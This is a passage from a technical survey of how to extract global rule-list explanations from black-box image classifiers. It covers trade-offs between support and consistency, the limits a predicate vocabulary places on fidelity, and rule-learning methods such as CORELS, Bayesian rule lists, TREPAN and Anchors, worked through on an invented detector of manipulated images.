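Testing a rare rule on fresh images can require a lot of them. If a rule's support is 0.3%, it takes roughly 20,000 new photographs to find 59 that match. An auditor could instead search for photographs that meet the rule's condition and submit only those to the model. This would give a usable estimate of consistency if the search doesn't favour one kind of photograph, but it wouldn't give an estimate of support.

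Yao, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Confident Black-Box Predictions*, measured this loss on six tables of data about people. They generated 1,000 random rules, each with a support of at least 2%, kept the one with the highest consistency and measured its consistency again on unseen data. Over 500 random splits, consistency fell by an average of 0.5 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on the table. These losses are small, but the tables have about 10,000 to 30,000 rows, so 2% can be hundreds of people. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, 2% is only 20 images, and the losses would probably be much larger.

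Coverage is also lower on new images. Vasu and colleagues' single-class explanations cover, by design, 100% of the images they were built from, but for streets and bedrooms, coverage of the validation images levelled off at about 85%.

### Trading support for consistency

Adding a condition to a rule can never increase its support, but it may remove exceptions. In the invented example, the rule that requires only uneven noise has 22% support and 85% consistency. Requiring a blurred edge as well lowers support to 7% and raises consistency to 97%, with 68 agreements out of 70. The rule that requires only a blurred edge has a slightly lower consistency of 95%, but it matches 50 more images. The 95% lower bounds on consistency are nearly the same, at about 91% for the stricter rule and 90% for the blurred-edge rule.

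Methods usually fix one of the two quantities and maximize the other. Ribeiro and colleagues set a minimum precision, 95% in their examples, and prefer the rule with the largest coverage that meets it. Rudin and Shaposhnik set the minimum at 100%. They are concerned about cases where a bank refuses a customer credit and gives a credit history of no more than ten years as the reason. If another customer with an equally short history got a loan, that contradicts the explanation. They therefore accept only rules with no exceptions in the bank's records, such as "all 500 people with a credit history under five years were predicted to default". They call this a "summary-explanation" because it would be true whether or not the model used credit history.

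To find such a rule, the program has to choose a few conditions that together exclude every record with the opposite answer. Rudin and Shaposhnik prove that this is at least as hard as the minimum set cover problem, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is always fast. It was manageable on their data, 9,871 applications for home-equity credit described by 23 features. For eight kinds of model, the rules had 2.14 conditions and matched 1,020 applicants on average.

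But 5% of the rules matched 13 applicants or fewer, so the average hides some very weak ones. A rule with no exceptions among 13 applicants could still have a true consistency of 79%, so new applicants may be exceptions. Even 79% is too generous for a rule that a program found by searching.

Perfectly consistent rules also become harder to find as the data grow, because each new record is a possible exception. On the same credit data, Peng and colleagues looked for the perfectly consistent rule with the largest support, allowing up to four conditions. It typically matched 18 people out of 100, 30 out of 1,000, and 22 out of 10,000. When they accepted a consistency of 85%, the typical number matched out of 1,000 rose from 30 to 156.

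The exact search for these relaxed rules took more than two hours once there were 4,000 records. Peng and colleagues' faster method solves 40 small problems, each with 100 records and a quarter of the features, and picks the best result. With 10,000 records, it found rules that matched about 960 people, but their consistency was around 77%, below the 85% target. Peng and colleagues also illustrate the benefit of accepting exceptions with two sentences that use identical conditions, one matching 594 people and the other 2,000. That can't happen within one data set, because accepting exceptions lets a broader rule qualify but doesn't change how many people a given rule matches.

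### When the model's threshold moves

Every consistency figure so far depends on the threshold, the score above which the model answers yes. Yao and colleagues start from this point. If the threshold is 50%, a patient with a predicted diabetes risk of 51% and another with 99% both get a yes, but if it is 90%, only the second does. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changes the consistency of any rule that matches both patients, although the model is the same.

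They therefore ignore the threshold and use the model's ranking. Sort the $N$ cases by score, so that the lowest has rank 1 and the highest has rank $N$. If an explanation matches a set $S$ of cases, its average black-box ranking (ABBR) is

$$\text{ABBR} = \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} n$$

In their example, there are 20 cases and the explanation matches those with ranks 14, 15, 16, 18 and 20. Its support is 5/20 = 0.25. The average rank is 16.6, which gives an ABBR of 16.6/20 = 0.83. The consistency of this explanation could be almost anything:

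| Cases to which the model answers yes | Matched cases among them | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| top 10 | 5 of 5 | 100% |
| top 6 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| top 4 | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| top 2 | 1 of 5 | 20% |

The average consistency over all 20 possible thresholds is 0.83, the same as the ABBR, and Yao and colleagues prove that the two are always equal. With the threshold at rank $m$, the model answers yes to every case ranked $m$ or higher. A case with rank $n$ therefore gets a yes at $n$ of the $N$ thresholds:

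$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S}[n \ge m] = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S}\frac{n}{N}$$

A random selection of cases has an ABBR of about 0.5. An explanation with support $s$ has an ABBR of at most about $1 - s/2$, which it reaches when it matches exactly the highest-ranked cases.

Yao and colleagues treat a high rank as a confident yes, but a high rank doesn't always mean a high score. If a detector screens ordinary uploads and finds almost nothing suspicious, a photograph in the top tenth may still score close to zero. The average also includes thresholds that nobody would choose, such as one that flags every image. If a detector's threshold is fixed, consistency at that threshold predicts its answers better than the average does. ABBR adds information about whether a rule picks out clear cases or borderline ones.

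They search for good explanations in two stages, starting by collecting candidate rules. For rules with up to two conditions, they use WizWhy, a commercial program from the company where two of the four researchers work. For longer rules, they train 50 decision trees to predict a case's rank and turn every path through a tree into a rule. They drop a candidate if another has larger support and an ABBR more than 1.1 times as high.

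The second stage starts with the candidates that have the highest ABBR and makes 500 attempts to swap one of them for another candidate. It keeps every improvement and occasionally accepts a worse combination, less often as the search goes on, to avoid getting stuck early. The user sets the target support, the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. Yao and colleagues call the result a "rule list", but the rules have no order. Every rule predicts yes, and a case matches the list if it matches any rule.

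The six tables cover income, diabetes, loan default, reoffending, schizophrenia and readmission to hospital. For each, the model was a random forest, which combines the votes of 500 decision trees. On held-out data, with target supports of 10% and 20%, the best lists achieved on average 92.6% of the possible improvement over a random selection. These lists always had the largest size allowed, five rules with up to four conditions each. Checklists, which predict yes if at least a certain number of conditions hold, did almost as well at 92.3% and are much shorter.

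The trade-off with support also appeared here. In the diabetes data, the two-condition rule with the highest ABBR (heart disease and high cholesterol) had 7% support and an ABBR of 0.902. The best four-condition rule had a higher ABBR of 0.964 but only 3% support.

Yao and colleagues also tested Rudin and Shaposhnik's perfectly consistent rules as candidates, with a minimum support of 10%. With the model's threshold at 50%, the final lists had a lower ABBR on all six tables, by amounts ranging from 0.02 for hospital readmission to 0.24 for income. With the threshold at 90%, the program produced no results in a reasonable time. Yao and colleagues attribute this to perfectly consistent rules being nearly impossible to find for such confident predictions.

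That explanation is plausible, but a program running out of time doesn't prove that no such rules exist. The 10% minimum was also high, given that a tenth of the rules in Rudin and Shaposhnik's own experiments matched at most 29 of 9,871 people. And the comparison used ABBR, which only one of the two methods tries to maximize when selecting candidates.

None of the six data sets contains images. The definition of ABBR and the proof would apply to images unchanged, because they require only a ranking and a record of which cases match. The search would also work, given a table showing which predicates hold for each photograph. The detector would have to return scores, since labels alone don't provide a ranking.

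The 92.6% is much less likely to hold for image classifiers. The random forests computed their predictions from the same columns that the rules use, such as age and blood pressure. An image classifier computes its scores from pixels, so gaps in the vocabulary could lower the figure. Errors in the predicates could also lower it. For example, false detections of blurred edges would add roughly random images to the matched set and pull the ABBR towards 0.5.

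## Choosing the words the rules may use

If two photographs have the same value for every predicate in the vocabulary, any rule list built from it gives them the same label, even when the model labels them differently. This puts an upper limit on fidelity that anyone can calculate before building a list.

### The best any list could do

Sort the images into groups with identical predicate values. A list gives one answer per group, so the best choice is the model's most common answer in that group. For a collection $X$, a model $F$ and groups $g$, the limit is

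$$\text{limit} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{g}\max_{y}|\{x \in g : F(x) = y\}|$$

The invented list uses two predicates, which produce four groups:

| Blurred edge | Uneven noise | Images | Detector: manipulated | Detector: authentic | Most agreements possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 70 | 68 | 2 | 68 |
| yes | no | 50 | 46 | 4 | 46 |
| no | yes | 150 | 120 | 30 | 120 |
| no | no | 730 | 66 | 664 | 664 |
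| Total | | 1,000 | 300 | 700 | 898 |

The invented list already reaches the limit of 0.898, so a better learning program could not improve the list's fidelity on these images without new words.

Now suppose we add the predicate "the image was resized". It is true of 80 of the 730 images in the last group, and the detector classifies 60 of those 80 as manipulated. The best answer for the 80 is therefore "manipulated", which matches the detector on 60 images. The best answer for the other 650 is still "authentic", which matches it on 644. This raises the group's total from 664 agreements to 704. If the new predicate changes no majority in the other three groups, the limit rises to 0.938.

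The list reaches the new limit with one more line above the default: "else if the image was resized, manipulated". The list then agrees with the detector on 294 of the 300 flagged photographs (98%, up from 78%) and on 644 of the 700 others (92%, down from 95%).

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* calls this the "equivalent points bound" and uses it to speed up the search for accurate lists. The bound there concerns agreement with true labels, but the same argument applies to agreement with the model's answers. *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2019) applies the bound to decision trees. The vocabulary sets the limit, so switching from a list to a tree or a formula doesn't raise it.

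The calculation becomes misleading when there are many predicates. If the 1,000 photographs were numbered in binary, ten predicates such as "the third digit is 1" would put every photograph in its own group and raise the limit to 100%, although the numbers have nothing to do with the detector. A large vocabulary of sensible words can have the same effect. It is safer to find each group's majority answer on half of the photographs and count agreements on the other half.

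In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much of a real scene classifier's behaviour they could reproduce using the names of 112 labelled objects and parts. Their surrogate was a weighted sum of yes-or-no labels, not a rule list. For comparison, they fitted a second surrogate to the classifier's internal features.

| Task | Agreement using object names | Agreement using internal features |
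|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% |
| 16 scene categories | 46.2% | 78.0% |

Six words were enough for the first task: sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling. In the second task, the surrogate reproduced 99% of the network's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven other categories. A surrogate using 112 labelled attributes did even worse on a similar network that identifies birds, matching 26.6% of its answers.

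These figures are not the formula's limits, because a list could use combinations of words that a weighted sum may miss. But the 16-category result suggests that words were missing. Adding eight unnamed features from inside the network raised agreement to over 75%. In a version with four such features, one responded most strongly to castle-like buildings, which hints at what to add.

### Six sources of predicates

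Predicates describe photographs, so somebody who can only query the model can in principle use any of these vocabularies:

| Vocabulary | Who or what supplies the labels | Typical error | What it cannot express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotated objects and parts | people | overlooked objects, inconsistent names | blur, noise, the shape of a part |
| Transferred labels | people for a few images, a program for the rest | wrong part names | parts that nobody named in the annotated images |
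| Superpixels | a program that groups similar pixels | regions that cut across objects | anything shared between images, until the regions have names |
| Fixed patches | a grid | several objects in one patch | the same object elsewhere in the picture |
| Measured statistics | a formula and a threshold | a badly placed threshold | what the picture shows |
| Concepts scored by a vision-language model | a program trained on images and captions | high scores for loosely related images | details that captions rarely mention |

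Annotated objects give the most readable rules, but somebody has to outline and name each one. Vasu and colleagues suggest using a segmentation program such as Segment Anything to outline them. Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava (2022), in *POEM*, used a pre-trained program that labels objects, parts, textures and colours directly in the images to be explained. They warn that words from a separate labelled collection may describe things that never occur in those images. One of their rules, "if bed then bedroom", matched 19% of images and agreed with the model on 99% of those. But "bed" in that rule also requires a strong response from a hidden unit linked to beds, so someone without access to the model could not apply it.

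Vasu and colleagues use only positive statements, such as "contains a bed", not "contains no bed". This need not lower the limit for an ordered list. If each group has a rule naming every predicate true of it, and the rules with the most predicates come first, each image reaches its own group's rule before any shorter one. An unordered formula without negations cannot separate the groups this way.

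Superpixels and patches avoid the naming problem but are hard to reuse across images. A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, and region 12 in one photograph does not correspond to region 12 in another. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) divides each image into a grid of 49 patches and searches for small combinations that keep the classifier's confidence high. This works well for explaining a single image, but "the top left patch matters" would make sense as a predicate for a whole collection only if the pictures were aligned, like passport photographs.

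The invented predicate "noise differs between regions" depends on a measured statistic. A program could estimate the noise in each region and answer yes if the highest value is at least twice the lowest. Raising the threshold to three times would change which photographs match but not the wording of the rule, so the threshold belongs in the report. Predicates of this kind matter most for detectors of manipulated images.

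A vision-language model can score images for concepts without labelled images. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) do this with CLIP in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that can be compared. For each concept, the researchers write several captions, average their embeddings and scale the result to a standard length. An image's score for the concept is the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the concept's, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

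CLIP places images and texts in separate regions of its space, which would distort the comparison, so Canizales and colleagues first subtract the average from each kind of embedding. A rule list also needs a threshold to turn the score into a yes or no. Their full method translates the classifier's internal features into CLIP's space, which requires access to the classifier. An outsider can skip that step and run CLIP directly on the photographs.

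People still choose the concepts in that method. *GIFT* instead makes small edits to images so that the classifier's answer changes, has a vision-language model describe the edits in words, and tests the resulting hypotheses by editing more images. This could find words that people would not have thought of.

### Copying labels from a few annotated images

For label transfer, *Beyond Local Explanations* and Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, use nearly the same procedure:

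1. People outline and name the parts in 15% of the images of each class. Rathore and Tadepalli pick these images at random, while *Beyond Local Explanations* picks them to include as many viewpoints as possible.
2. For each unlabelled image, the program finds the most similar labelled image of the same class. A bird facing left should be paired with another bird facing left.
3. It divides the unlabelled image into superpixels, 60 per image in *Beyond Local Explanations*.
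4. It looks for the point in the labelled image that best matches the centre of each superpixel. It compares features from several layers of a network, so that both fine texture and overall shape count. Each possible match also votes for a shift between the two images, and matches gain weight if many others imply a similar shift. This makes it less likely that a tail will match a wing that happens to have similar feathers.
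5. Each superpixel takes the name of the part at its matching point.

The second step in *Beyond Local Explanations* uses internal features from the classifier, weighted by how much each raises the classifier's score for the class. Someone without access to those features would need a separate network for both this step and the fourth, and the labels would depend on that network's measure of similarity.

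Rathore and Tadepalli checked the transferred names on 158 classes that already had part labels. On average, 84.28% of the regions got the right name, with 95% for sports cars and 84% for Walker hounds. If an explanation relies on three regions and the errors are independent, all three names will be right about 60% of the time. Errors may matter less when several regions belong to the same part.

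*Beyond Local Explanations* then built an explanation for each class from combinations of parts that suffice for the classifier's answer. Test coverage here is the share of a class's test images for which at least one such combination also appears in the class's explanation. The table gives the average over classes for three networks:

| Images | Names available | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
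|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms and streets | 150 | 48.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |
| Birds | 9 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| Cars | 9 | 98.5% | 99.3% | 97.2% |

The room and street pictures came with their own labels, so errors in label transfer cannot explain their low coverage. Coverage also varied more between those classes, with a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points, compared with 1 to 3 for cars. *Beyond Local Explanations* attributes this to the larger vocabulary and to objects, such as beds, that share a name but look very different. It also takes the higher figures for birds and cars as evidence that named parts and label transfer help.

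The second conclusion is doubtful. Nine names allow only 511 combinations, so a combination found in a test image has probably occurred before. A vocabulary with the single word "car" would get 100% coverage but explain nothing. High coverage can also occur with very low fidelity. The car pictures show 196 models, nearly all of which have wheels, doors and headlights. If all nine parts were visible in every photograph, the whole collection would form one group, and even the best list would give the same answer for every car. Rathore and Tadepalli acknowledge that the same explanation may hold for several classes.

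They also tried predicates about the arrangement of parts, such as "the head is above the body". On birds and cars, these covered more test images than plain part names did, but not on a broader collection. Arrangements can distinguish images that contain the same parts, though mirroring a photograph changes whether "left of" holds.

### Different words for the same model

The collection that supplies the labels can change an explanation completely. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained one scene classifier with two labelled collections, ADE20K and Pascal. They used the same method both times, again a weighted sum of labels. These are some of the words with the largest weights:

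| Classifier's answer | With ADE20K | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images but 0.5% of the ADE20K images, which may be why "dog" appears in the explanation of corn fields. A missing word doesn't explain every difference. "Grandstand" was available in Pascal, since it appears in the Pascal explanation of car showrooms, but it is absent from the explanation of hockey arenas.

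Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection of photographs that resembles the model's training data, but an outsider often doesn't know what that data was. For predicting the model's answers, it is more useful to use photographs from the setting where people will apply the list.

The way a program divides an image also affects the result. *MOXIE* (Chowdhury and Dubey, 2026) searched for sets of regions that keep a medical classifier's confidence close to its original value when everything else is black. With the same classifier and search method, the paper compared four ways of dividing an image into about 100 regions. On 50 images of blood cells, a combined score for preserving confidence and using few regions ranged from 0.51 to 0.68 across the four, where 1 is best.

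The two methods with the best scores, Watershed and Felzenszwalb, produce regions of unequal size. Their explanations contained fewer regions, but in the examples Chowdhury and Dubey show, those regions covered more of the image. Ten regions out of 100 could cover a tenth of an image or half of it, so the share of pixels is a better measure of explanation size than the number of regions.

On 50 images of skin lesions, all four methods scored between 0.92 and 0.94. This is weak evidence of how much the division matters, because the classifier gave 38 of the images the same label and stayed almost fully confident when only about 1% of the picture was visible.

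### Missing, misdetected or drawn differently

A vocabulary can fail because it lacks a predicate, because a program detects a predicate incorrectly, or because the model's boundary for a predicate differs from the one people use. All three problems can lower fidelity, but they need different fixes.

"The image was resized" was a missing predicate. Such gaps show up as groups of images that have identical predicate values but that the model classifies differently. In the invented example, the last group, with 66 flagged photographs and 664 others, is the one to examine. Comparing the two sets by eye or measuring their file properties might suggest the missing predicate.

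Detection errors can be harder to notice. Suppose the program that looks for blurred edges misses half of them at random. The first rule then matches about 60 photographs instead of 120, but its consistency is still about 95%. The second rule matches many of the missed images because they also have uneven noise, so the list's fidelity drops only from 0.898 to about 0.877. False alarms are easier to notice. If the program finds all the real blurred edges but also reports them in one in 60 photographs from the last group, at random, the first rule's consistency falls to about 66%.

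Mirhaji and colleagues show that choosing the correct rule can depend heavily on detecting concepts accurately. They trained detectors for 16 concepts in computer-generated images and used them to choose among six rules written in advance. Two versions of the same network each classified more than 94% of the images correctly. With one version, the concept detectors were right 93.3% of the time and the method chose the correct rule for 93.7% of images. With the other, these figures were 56.9% and 54.0%. This shows that a good classifier doesn't guarantee good predicates, although it isn't a controlled experiment because the versions were trained differently.

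Detectors may also be less accurate on images other than those used to test them. One of Mirhaji and colleagues' networks classified 99.7% of bee photographs correctly, and its concept detectors were 96.4% accurate on selected examples. On field photographs, the method chose the correct rule only 85.8% of the time. Mirhaji and colleagues point out that features may be hidden or visible only from certain angles, but nobody checked which features each photograph showed. The "correct" rule was based on the type of bee, so if the hind legs were out of view, a detector that found no pollen on them would count as wrong.

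Human labels have errors too. In a study with 125 participants, described in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, people recognized 72% of the concepts present in an image when they had eight to check, and 57% when they had 32.

The third failure can occur even if people would judge every label correct. *Beyond Local Explanations* gives the example of a model that recognizes a robin by the shape of its beak. The explanation may contain the word "beak", but every bird has a beak, and the word leaves out the shape. In the invented case, the detector might respond only to blur of a certain width, while people call any soft outline a blurred edge.

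A model built around human words provides some evidence of this mismatch. A Concept Bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then uses those predictions to identify the species. In *ELUDE*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tried to reproduce such a model's answers from people's yes-or-no labels for the same 112 attributes, and matched them on only 29.4% of images. They had only about 17 images per species to fit the surrogate, which must have made the task harder. But adding eight unnamed features raised the figure to over 80% with the same images, so a shortage of data isn't the whole explanation. The researchers' explanation is that the model's attribute scores carry more information than yes-or-no labels.

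To find out which failure is responsible, researchers can first have people label a random sample of the photographs for every predicate in the list. If the list agrees with the model more often when it uses these labels, the detectors need work. If it doesn't, researchers can try splitting a broad predicate into narrower ones, such as "blur less than five pixels wide" and "wider blur", and recalculating the limit on fresh images. A clear rise suggests the old boundary was in the wrong place. If the limit doesn't change, the vocabulary probably needs a new word.

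## Learning a list from the model's own answers

Once every photograph has a yes or no for each predicate, the collection is a table, and any program that learns rules from tables can build the list. The model's answers simply take the place of the true labels:

1. Collect photographs and record which predicates hold for each one.
2. Submit each photograph to the model and write down its answer.
3. Gather candidate conditions, usually every combination of predicates that is short enough and holds for enough photographs.
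4. Choose some candidates and put them in order. Each rule, and the default, gets the answer that the model gives most often for the photographs that reach it.
5. Measure fidelity on photographs that played no part in the earlier steps.

For the first step, *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two alternatives to comparing embeddings. One runs an object detector that accepts any phrase, and counts a concept as present if the detector's score passes a threshold. The other asks a vision-language model whether each concept is present in each image, which takes 400,000 questions for 40 predicates and 10,000 photographs. *UNBOX* (2026) describes a classifier's classes in words, using only the probabilities the classifier returns. It doesn't build rules, but its descriptions could suggest predicates.

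The third step is routine. *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* (Letham, Rudin and colleagues, 2015) starts from more than 4,000 facts about patients and keeps every condition that combines at most two facts and holds for at least 10% of patients. This leaves about 2,200 candidates, and any mining program with the same limits would return the same ones. *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (Yuan, Barr and colleagues, 2022) instead trains trees on the model's answers and turns the paths into rules.

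Choosing and ordering the rules is the hard part. With 2,200 candidates, there are more than ten billion ordered lists of just three rules.

### CORELS: a fixed price per rule

CORELS, the program presented in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, gives a list of $K$ rules the score

$$R = \text{share of errors} + \lambda K$$

and looks for the lowest score. The paper counts errors against true labels. For extraction, an error is a disagreement with the model. If $\lambda$ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it removes disagreements on more than 1% of the images.

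The invented list disagrees with the detector on 102 of the 1,000 photographs. The longer version, which also has the rule "else if the image was resized, manipulated", disagrees on 62.

| List | Disagreements | Score if λ = 0.01 | Score if λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rules | 0.102 | 0.122 | 0.202 |
| Three rules | 0.062 | 0.092 | 0.212 |

The third rule reduces disagreement by 4 percentage points, so CORELS selects the longer list whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.04. The right value of $\lambda$ depends on how much fidelity the reader would give up for a shorter list, and can't be determined from the data.

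CORELS builds lists from the top, which lets it avoid scoring every list. Later rules cannot change the answer for a photograph that an earlier rule has matched, so the disagreements among matched photographs are permanent. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.092, and another list starts with a rule that matches 400 photographs and disagrees with the detector on 100 of them. With $\lambda$ = 0.01, no list that starts with that rule can score below 0.100 + 0.010 = 0.110, so CORELS discards them all. On tables with hundreds of candidate rules and thousands of rows, CORELS generally found the best list in seconds and proved it was the best within about ten minutes.

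"Certifiably optimal" means that no other list built from the same candidates has a lower score on the same training data with the same $\lambda$. The certificate doesn't cover new photographs, predicates missing from the vocabulary or conditions that the mining step excluded, and it holds only if the search finishes. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that optimality depends on sufficient time and memory. According to *Fairwashing* (2019), CORELS can stop early on data with many predicates and return a list that may not be optimal. A report should therefore state whether the search finished.

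### Bayesian rule lists: a fixed prior against growing evidence

Letham and colleagues treat the list as an unknown to infer from the data. The user states in advance how many rules to expect and how many conditions per rule, and these expectations define a prior probability for every possible list. The program multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers if each line of the list produces "manipulated" at its own constant rate. For a line that decides $n$ photographs, $k$ of which the model flags, averaging over all possible rates gives

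$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

and the likelihood of the whole list is the product over its lines, including the default.

On the invented data, the likelihood is about $10^{60}$ times higher for the three-rule list than for the two-rule list. With 40 single predicates to choose from and the settings that Letham and colleagues used for their patients (about three rules with one condition each), the prior probability of the shorter list is only 57 times higher. The longer list therefore has a much higher posterior probability, although CORELS would reject it at $\lambda$ = 0.05. Its advantage would grow with more photographs, because the likelihood ratio is a product over images while the prior stays the same. In CORELS, the penalty for each rule is a fixed share of the images, so a million photographs with the same proportions would not change its choice.

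The likelihood also rewards rules that don't change any answer. One of Letham and colleagues' lists predicts strokes in seven lines, and only the first gives a risk above 50%. The last two separate a risk of 4.6% from one of 8.7%, which is useful to a doctor. But if the list only has to answer yes or no at a threshold of 50%, a single default could replace the last six lines. Rules like these don't improve fidelity when the list is meant to imitate a classifier's labels, and they make it longer.

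The program searches by randomly moving, adding or removing a rule, then accepting or rejecting the new list according to its probability. It runs this search from three starting points and checks that the runs converge. Letham and colleagues then pick the most probable list among those of about average length and complexity, because the most probable list overall may be much shorter than is typical.

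They tested the method on the final boards of noughts and crosses, where the task is to say whether X has won. It found all eight winning lines and made no errors. C5.0 and CART, two tree learners that choose the best split at each step and never revise it, were right on 94% and 90% of boards. This test used true labels rather than a model's answers, but never revising earlier choices could also make an extracted list longer or less faithful than necessary.

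### Why extra queries help

A learning program runs out of examples as its rules become more specific. Only 50 of the 1,000 invented photographs have a blurred edge without uneven noise, and adding a predicate that holds for a tenth of them leaves only five. Getting more examples with true labels would require somebody to find and label more photographs, but a model can label as many new inputs as the budget allows.

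TREPAN, the tree-extraction program by Craven and Shavlik, uses this wherever examples are sparse. Before choosing a split, it collects the training examples that reach that point in the tree. If there are fewer than 1,000, it invents more by drawing random feature values that satisfy all the conditions on the path, and asks the network to label them. It extends the tree at the branch with the highest value of

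$$\text{share of inputs reaching the branch} \times (1 - \text{fidelity there})$$

A branch that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it comes before a branch that receives 5% with 60% fidelity, which scores 0.02.

The extracted trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases across four tabular datasets. They were also more accurate than trees that C4.5, the predecessor of C5.0, learned directly from the true labels. On the heart-disease data, which has only 303 patients, the extracted trees were 81.8% accurate and the C4.5 trees were 71.0% accurate. This comparison doesn't show how much the queries alone helped, because C4.5 lacked both the network's answers and the extra examples.

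Ming and colleagues tested how the number of queries affects RuleMatrix, their system for extracting and displaying rule lists. RuleMatrix estimates how the features vary together in the training data, draws artificial rows from that estimate, has the model label them and fits a later version of the Bayesian rule list. The tests used between a quarter and eight times as many artificial rows as training rows. As the number of artificial rows grew, fidelity generally rose, but the lists also became much longer, as the calculation with the invented list would suggest. Ming and colleagues advise starting with as many artificial rows as real ones and adding more until fidelity is good or the list becomes too long, for example more than 60 rules.

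Average fidelity on seven tables ranged from 86.8% to 97.9% with two or four times as many artificial rows as real ones. Fidelity fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 89.1% for one with four on data from a bank's marketing campaign. These 2018 results are useful history, but the models were small and none of the data were images.

### A row without a picture

The sampling methods in TREPAN and RuleMatrix do not carry over directly to photographs. A program can easily invent the row "blurred edge: yes, uneven noise: no, resized: yes", but the detector takes pixels as input, so someone must find, edit or generate a matching picture. Some rows also describe impossible pictures. For example, TREPAN draws each unconstrained feature separately, so it could combine "contains no face" with "a blurred edge surrounds a face".

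Guidotti and colleagues avoid the problem with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild the image from them. Their method samples new sets of numbers, decodes them into pictures, discards any that a second network classifies as unrealistic, and has the classifier label the rest. Every row then has a picture. But the numbers have no names, so readers can't interpret a rule about them, and the method shows example pictures instead. The pictures in their tests were at most 32 by 32 pixels.

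Another option is to create images with the features needed. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) gives an AI agent tools for generating images from text, editing existing ones and reading the classifier's scores. The same tools could fill in missing rows, but someone would then have to recheck every predicate, because an edit that adds a blurred edge may also change the noise.

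This problem is worse for detectors of manipulated images, because every edited or generated picture is itself manipulated, and the detector may respond to traces of the editing program instead of the predicate under study. Searching a large collection for real photographs with the required combination is safer, though there may be few or none if the combination is rare.

### Merging explanations of single images

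A program can also explain many inputs separately and combine the results, instead of learning one list from the whole table. For example, it can combine rules from Anchors, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues. For a photograph, Anchors starts with an empty rule and adds superpixels. To estimate a rule's consistency, it keeps the rule's superpixels, covers the rest with parts of another image and counts how often the classifier still gives its original answer.

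Suppose the model still answers "beagle" for 96 of 100 composites and the target is 95%. The true rate could still be below the target, so the program makes more composites until it is confident whether the rate meets the target. It spends most of its queries on candidate rules that are hard to tell apart, and keeps the ten best candidates at each stage so that it can recover from a bad early choice.

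Ribeiro and colleagues then describe the whole model by picking the rules that together cover as many validation cases as possible. On three tabular datasets, with three models each, the rules predicted the model's answers with an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% on the cases they matched, and the average rule matched 1.1% to 28.6% of test cases. In the dataset on released prisoners, ten well-chosen rules covered about half the cases for one model.

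For image classification, "Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" reports only an example, a beagle whose predicted label stays the same when the background is underwater or the dog's legs are missing. The paper acknowledges that these composites are unrealistic and that the resulting explanations can't be compared across images. The explanations therefore can't be merged unless the superpixels are first given names that mean the same thing in every photograph.

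*CFIRE* starts from attributions, which score how much each feature contributed to one answer. For each class, it works as follows:

1. Collect the inputs that the model assigns to the class.
2. Run a local explainer on each input and mark the features that receive more than 1% of the total attribution.
3. Find groups of features that are often marked together. It keeps only groups that cannot grow without losing some of the inputs they came from, which removes redundant groups.
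4. For each group, take the smallest range of values that contains the relevant inputs. If inputs from other classes also fall inside, split the ranges with a small decision tree.
5. Pick rules one at a time, each time taking the one that covers the most remaining inputs, until the class is covered.

The result is an OR of ANDs for each class, not an ordered list. The experiments used 14 tables and 50 neural networks per table. *CFIRE* counts a result as complete if it has a rule for every class and beats chance. The paper's method failed this test for 13 of the 700 networks, while Anchors failed for 564 when limited to about the same number of rules. Without that limit, Anchors failed for 65 and had a better f-score on 8 of the 14 tables, but it needed 2.2 times as many rules on average.

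None of these experiments used images. Of the three explainers tested, LIME and KernelSHAP only need to query the model, while Integrated Gradients needs access to the network's internals. Applying the method to predicates would also bring back the problem of missing pictures, because LIME and KernelSHAP would have to measure how the classifier's score changes when "blurred edge" is switched off, and that requires a picture without the blurred edge.

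### Results on images

| Method | Tested on | Learned from | Reported agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREPAN | 4 tables | model's answers | 85.7–95.9% |
| RuleMatrix | 7 tables | model's answers | 86.8–97.9% |
| Bayesian rule lists | tables | true labels | not applicable |
| CORELS | tables | true labels | not applicable |
| Anchors | 3 tables, examples from images and text | model's answers | 93.4–99.7% where a rule applies |
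| CFIRE | 14 tables | model's answers | average f-score 0.41–0.96 |
| AtomEx | photographs | model's answers | 98.4%, balanced |

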